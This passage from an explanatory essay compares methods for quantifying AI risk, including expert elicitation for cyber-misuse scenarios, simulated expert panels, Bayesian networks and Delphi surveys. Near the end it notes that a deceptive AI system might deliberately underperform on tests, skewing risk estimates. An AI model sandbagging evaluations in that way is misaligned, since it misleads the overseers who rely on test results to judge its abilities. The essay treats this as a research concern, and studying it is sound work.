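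The chance of success is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. The team took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attackers' aims, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. It kept a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. Experts estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, so the model needs one probability per step instead of a full table of conditional probabilities. The team also avoided steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path. MTAIR had no such catalogue, and many of its nodes exist because their outcome changes what happens next.

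The team first estimated every quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. It relied on crime statistics, incident reports and case studies, then asked a specialist to review each model. As a test, it secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, but it suggests that a specialist can recognise a wrong number in a field with a long record of attacks.

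Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability. The team defines that ability by the hardest task the AI can solve more than nine times out of ten on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems. It asks how likely an attacker with that AI would be to complete a given step. Experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.

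This wording avoids much of the trouble that MTAIR had with HLMI. Experts do not have to predict when an AI system will reach a certain ability or agree on what intelligence is, and anyone with access to the system can check whether it solves the task. Experts still have to judge what success on a test implies for real crime. The team used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on real software flaws. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the nine scenarios involve phishing. A benchmark also stops being useful here once AI systems can solve every task in it, because it can no longer distinguish between them.

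### What nine experts were asked

The team collected its estimates with the IDEA protocol, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Experts first answer alone, then discuss one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again alone. The analysts combine only the second answers. Each estimate consists of four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between them. Experts choose that confidence level themselves, which is meant to reduce overconfidence.

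For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked on only one of the paper's nine scenarios, in which a skilled criminal group breaks into a small company, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. The model had ten quantities, each estimated at five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to make 50 estimates per round. Each estimate required four numbers, so each expert had to provide 400 numbers over two rounds, plus written reasons. Forecasters with strong track records led the online discussion between the rounds.

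The work for one model could take up to a month part-time, even though the team left out steps that had at least an 85 percent chance of success without AI.

Asking the same experts about every node helped with the averaging problem described earlier. Each Monte Carlo round picks one expert at random and draws every quantity from that expert's answers. For the two invented experts who agreed on a 0.09 chance of catastrophe, this method gives 0.09, whereas averaging at each node gave 0.25. MTAIR could not have used this method under its plan to ask different experts about different nodes.

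The method does not capture doubts that affect several of one expert's answers. An expert who suspects that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do should probably lower many of the 50 estimates together, but the computer draws each quantity separately. Tying the estimates to a given level of AI ability removes some of this dependence. A modeller commenting on the LessWrong forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* said that statistical methods could link the quantities, but experts would then also have to estimate the strength of the links. The modeller was not sure the gain would be worth the extra work.

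#### How far the experts agreed

The nine experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. The spread in the quantity estimates also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as people who take disagreement seriously might. The correlation averaged 0.38, but ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. It measures how people express doubt, so a group could score well while disagreeing widely. A high correlation also wouldn't show that the estimates were accurate, since the whole group might be wrong.

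Two of the answers look like slips or misunderstandings. One expert's value for attacks with AI was a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. With outside evidence for the model's baseline, the team could at least tell that the first answer was odd.

The modeller on LessWrong wrote that experts often interpret questions differently "even for very narrow steps". If people disagree about what a question about breaking into a company's network means, the MTAIR team's concern about a term like "mesa-optimizer" seems well founded.

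### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model answered in the role of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists, each with a written profile. One, for example, leads simulated attacks on large companies and cares most about what works in real conditions. In each role, the model had to work through the benchmark task, make a first estimate and check it before giving a final one. A human expert then reviewed all the values for implausible ones.

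The ransomware scenario allows a comparison, because the team ran both the human and the simulated panel on it.

| | Simulated panel compared with the human panel |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | Within 6 percent on average, and never more than 15 percent apart |
| Quantities | Often lower, by up to 70 percent |
| Increase in total risk from AI | Much smaller, in some cases by more than a factor of ten |
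| Spread among panel members | Smaller |
| Effect of harder benchmark tasks | Estimated risk sometimes falls, though it should not |

The gap in total risk can be so large because the model multiplies its quantities. If a simulated panel agrees with people on the probabilities but gives values half as high for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, its total is an eighth as high.

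The simulated panel's ranges also affected the results. The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but appeared to reduce it in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. However, Murray and colleagues also noticed that the simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one.

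That can reduce the average even if the best guess rises. For quantities, the team uses a distribution whose average is

(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

In a made-up example that simplifies how the team fits ranges, the baseline damage has a best guess of 10 and a range of 5 to 100, which has an average of about 24. A simulated expert then raises the best guess to 12 and gives a range of 9 to 15, which has an average of 12. The higher best guess implies that AI makes the damage slightly worse, but the narrower range cuts the model's expected damage by about half. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions.

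The smaller spread among the simulated experts' estimates is hard to interpret as agreement, since all five profiles ran on the same language model. A second round did not noticeably improve the estimates, perhaps because the profiles shared the same training data and so could not tell one another about new cases, as people in a discussion can.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for simulated panels because they are cheap and fast enough to produce thousands of estimates, which would remove the limit on the number of nodes, and because other researchers can inspect their reasoning. But participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* were concerned that the approach had little empirical validation. The paper adds that the approach is circular, because the system that estimates the risk is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. Human panels are also an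 uncertain standard for judging simulated ones. In an earlier test by the SaferAI team, the simulated estimates closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts.

For MTAIR's questions, a simulated panel would have even less evidence to draw on. A language model's training data includes accounts of many real ransomware attacks, but its material on misaligned superintelligence is mostly the debate that MTAIR was trying to map.

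### A Bayesian network for phishing

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) proposed using a Bayesian network, the kind of model Manheim had decided against. They wanted to determine when an AI system makes cyber risk intolerable. AI companies mostly define that point by the system's capabilities, but a Bayesian network can also include attackers' goals and the strength of their targets' defenses.

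Jackson and colleagues' case study on phishing breaks findings about AI's effects, such as more convincing messages and better targeting, into variables that researchers can measure. They intended the probabilities to be based on benchmarks, simulated attacks and other evaluations. They offered the case study to illustrate the approach and did not propose a definitive threshold.

They acknowledged difficulties that MTAIR had also faced. The probability tables grow quickly, the network cannot contain loops, and experts struggle to give well-calibrated numbers where records are few. These problems are not limited to questions about superintelligence, since they also arise in modeling phishing, which happens every day.

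### Extracting numbers from written arguments

A later project called AMTAIR, which produced *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, aims to use language models to extract the structure of an argument and its probabilities from what experts have already written. This would automate part of what the MTAIR team did by hand when it turned papers and blog posts into diagrams.

Carlsmith's report is an easy case. A program would have to find his six numbered propositions, recognise that each assumes the earlier ones, and copy the figures. A person can check the result against the text. But even a perfect copy would give only his 2021 view, and someone would have to ask him for the figures behind his later, higher estimate.

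Most texts are harder to convert to probabilities because they use words such as "likely" or "could". If a program turns "likely" into 0.7, the number is its interpretation of what the author meant. Authors also rarely discuss every combination of conditions. An essay might cover three of the 32 cases for a yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no inputs. An interviewer can ask about the other 29, but a program working from the essay can only infer them or leave them blank.

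Extraction also risks double counting. Ten essays that repeat the same argument would yield ten probabilities, even if only one person had worked the number out. Agreement between the program and a careful human reader would show that the program had read the essays correctly, but would not add any expert judgment. Extraction seems more useful for the earlier stage, since an expert could correct a draft diagram of their own argument much faster than they could draw one.

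### Asking about the risk directly

The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had 272 experts, about thirty times as many as SaferAI's panel. Over three rounds in late 2025, they rated 24 risks. They also judged which parts of society were most vulnerable, and most often named information, finance and national security.

Rating a whole risk takes much less work than filling in a model of it. Respondents can draw on everything they know without giving a probability for each step, which makes it practical to ask hundreds of people about many risks. But two people can give the same rating for different reasons. Some of these reasons are in the comments on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a page about the results. One expert expected power to stay concentrated because the organisations that develop AI are also well placed to profit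 from it. In MTAIR's diagram, this would be an arrow between two nodes, and other experts could have estimated the strength of the connection.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes something in between. Its researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters, about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if language models had several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. In MTAIR's terms, this is a diagram with two nodes and one arrow. It shows that experts think such abilities would greatly raise the risk, but not whether this is mainly because more people would attempt an attack or because more attempts would succeed.

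Researchers disagree about whether broad or narrow questions are easier to interpret. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the SaferAI team warns that experts who estimate very narrow steps may each imagine a different mechanism, so the combined result may not describe any coherent scenario. With a broader question, they at least all estimate the same outcome. The modeller on LessWrong worried, conversely, that experts who answer a broad question have very different scenarios in mind without anyone noticing. For someone who needs only an overall probability, the first problem is probably more serious. For MTAIR, which wanted to know why people disagreed, the second would have been more serious.

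### Applying these methods to the large model

The hardware module is the part of MTAIR's large model most similar to SaferAI's work. Past prices of computing power are on record, so an expert can start from a known growth rate, and within a few years others can compare the forecast with what happened. SaferAI's models can be checked in a similar way. One of them predicts a large rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and the team thinks companies that track cybercrime could detect it. But attackers gain access to several new AI systems at once, so it is hard to attribute a change to one level of ability.

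Most of the modules on learned optimization and failure have no such record. The SaferAI team believed its method could extend to loss of control over AI, but had tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. It acknowledged that a baseline without AI makes little sense when the AI system itself is the danger. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, loss of control also has no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, so the modellers would first have to agree on the steps.

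Test results are also less reliable evidence for these modules, because a deceptive system might perform badly on purpose, whereas a criminal's AI system has no obvious reason to hide its hacking skills. The SaferAI team noted that deliberate underperformance would lead to underestimates in every model that relies on such tests, and could matter more than any other quantity in those models.

Expert time would be a problem even if the questions were clear. At SaferAI's rate of 50 estimates in up to a month, the 640 probabilities of the hypothetical twenty-node model could take each expert about a year of part-time work. Using noisy-OR would reduce the 640 probabilities to 100 numbers, which could take two months. Recruitment would also be harder. If one in five people accepted, as in SaferAI's study, a panel of nine from each of three fields would mean inviting about 130 people.

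The project could have divided the large model into parts and given each to its own panel. Participants in the 2026 workshop leaned towards this approach and expected the field to need several models instead of one. They thought separate models could be useful even if their totals differed, provided they ranked safety measures in the same order. The paper about the workshop shares authors with both the SaferAI and the Bayesian-network work, so it isn't an independent assessment of either.

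But separate models do not give a total risk. SaferAI's nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and the team had to narrow each one further to make the estimates credible. Dividing MTAIR's diagram would also cut arrows between the parts, such as the one from the date of HLMI to the success of safety research. The number of possible pairwise connections grows quickly, from 45 for ten quantities to 4,950 for a hundred. Most current risk models avoid this problem by assuming the quantities are independent, but MTAIR drew its diagram largely to show how they depend on one another.
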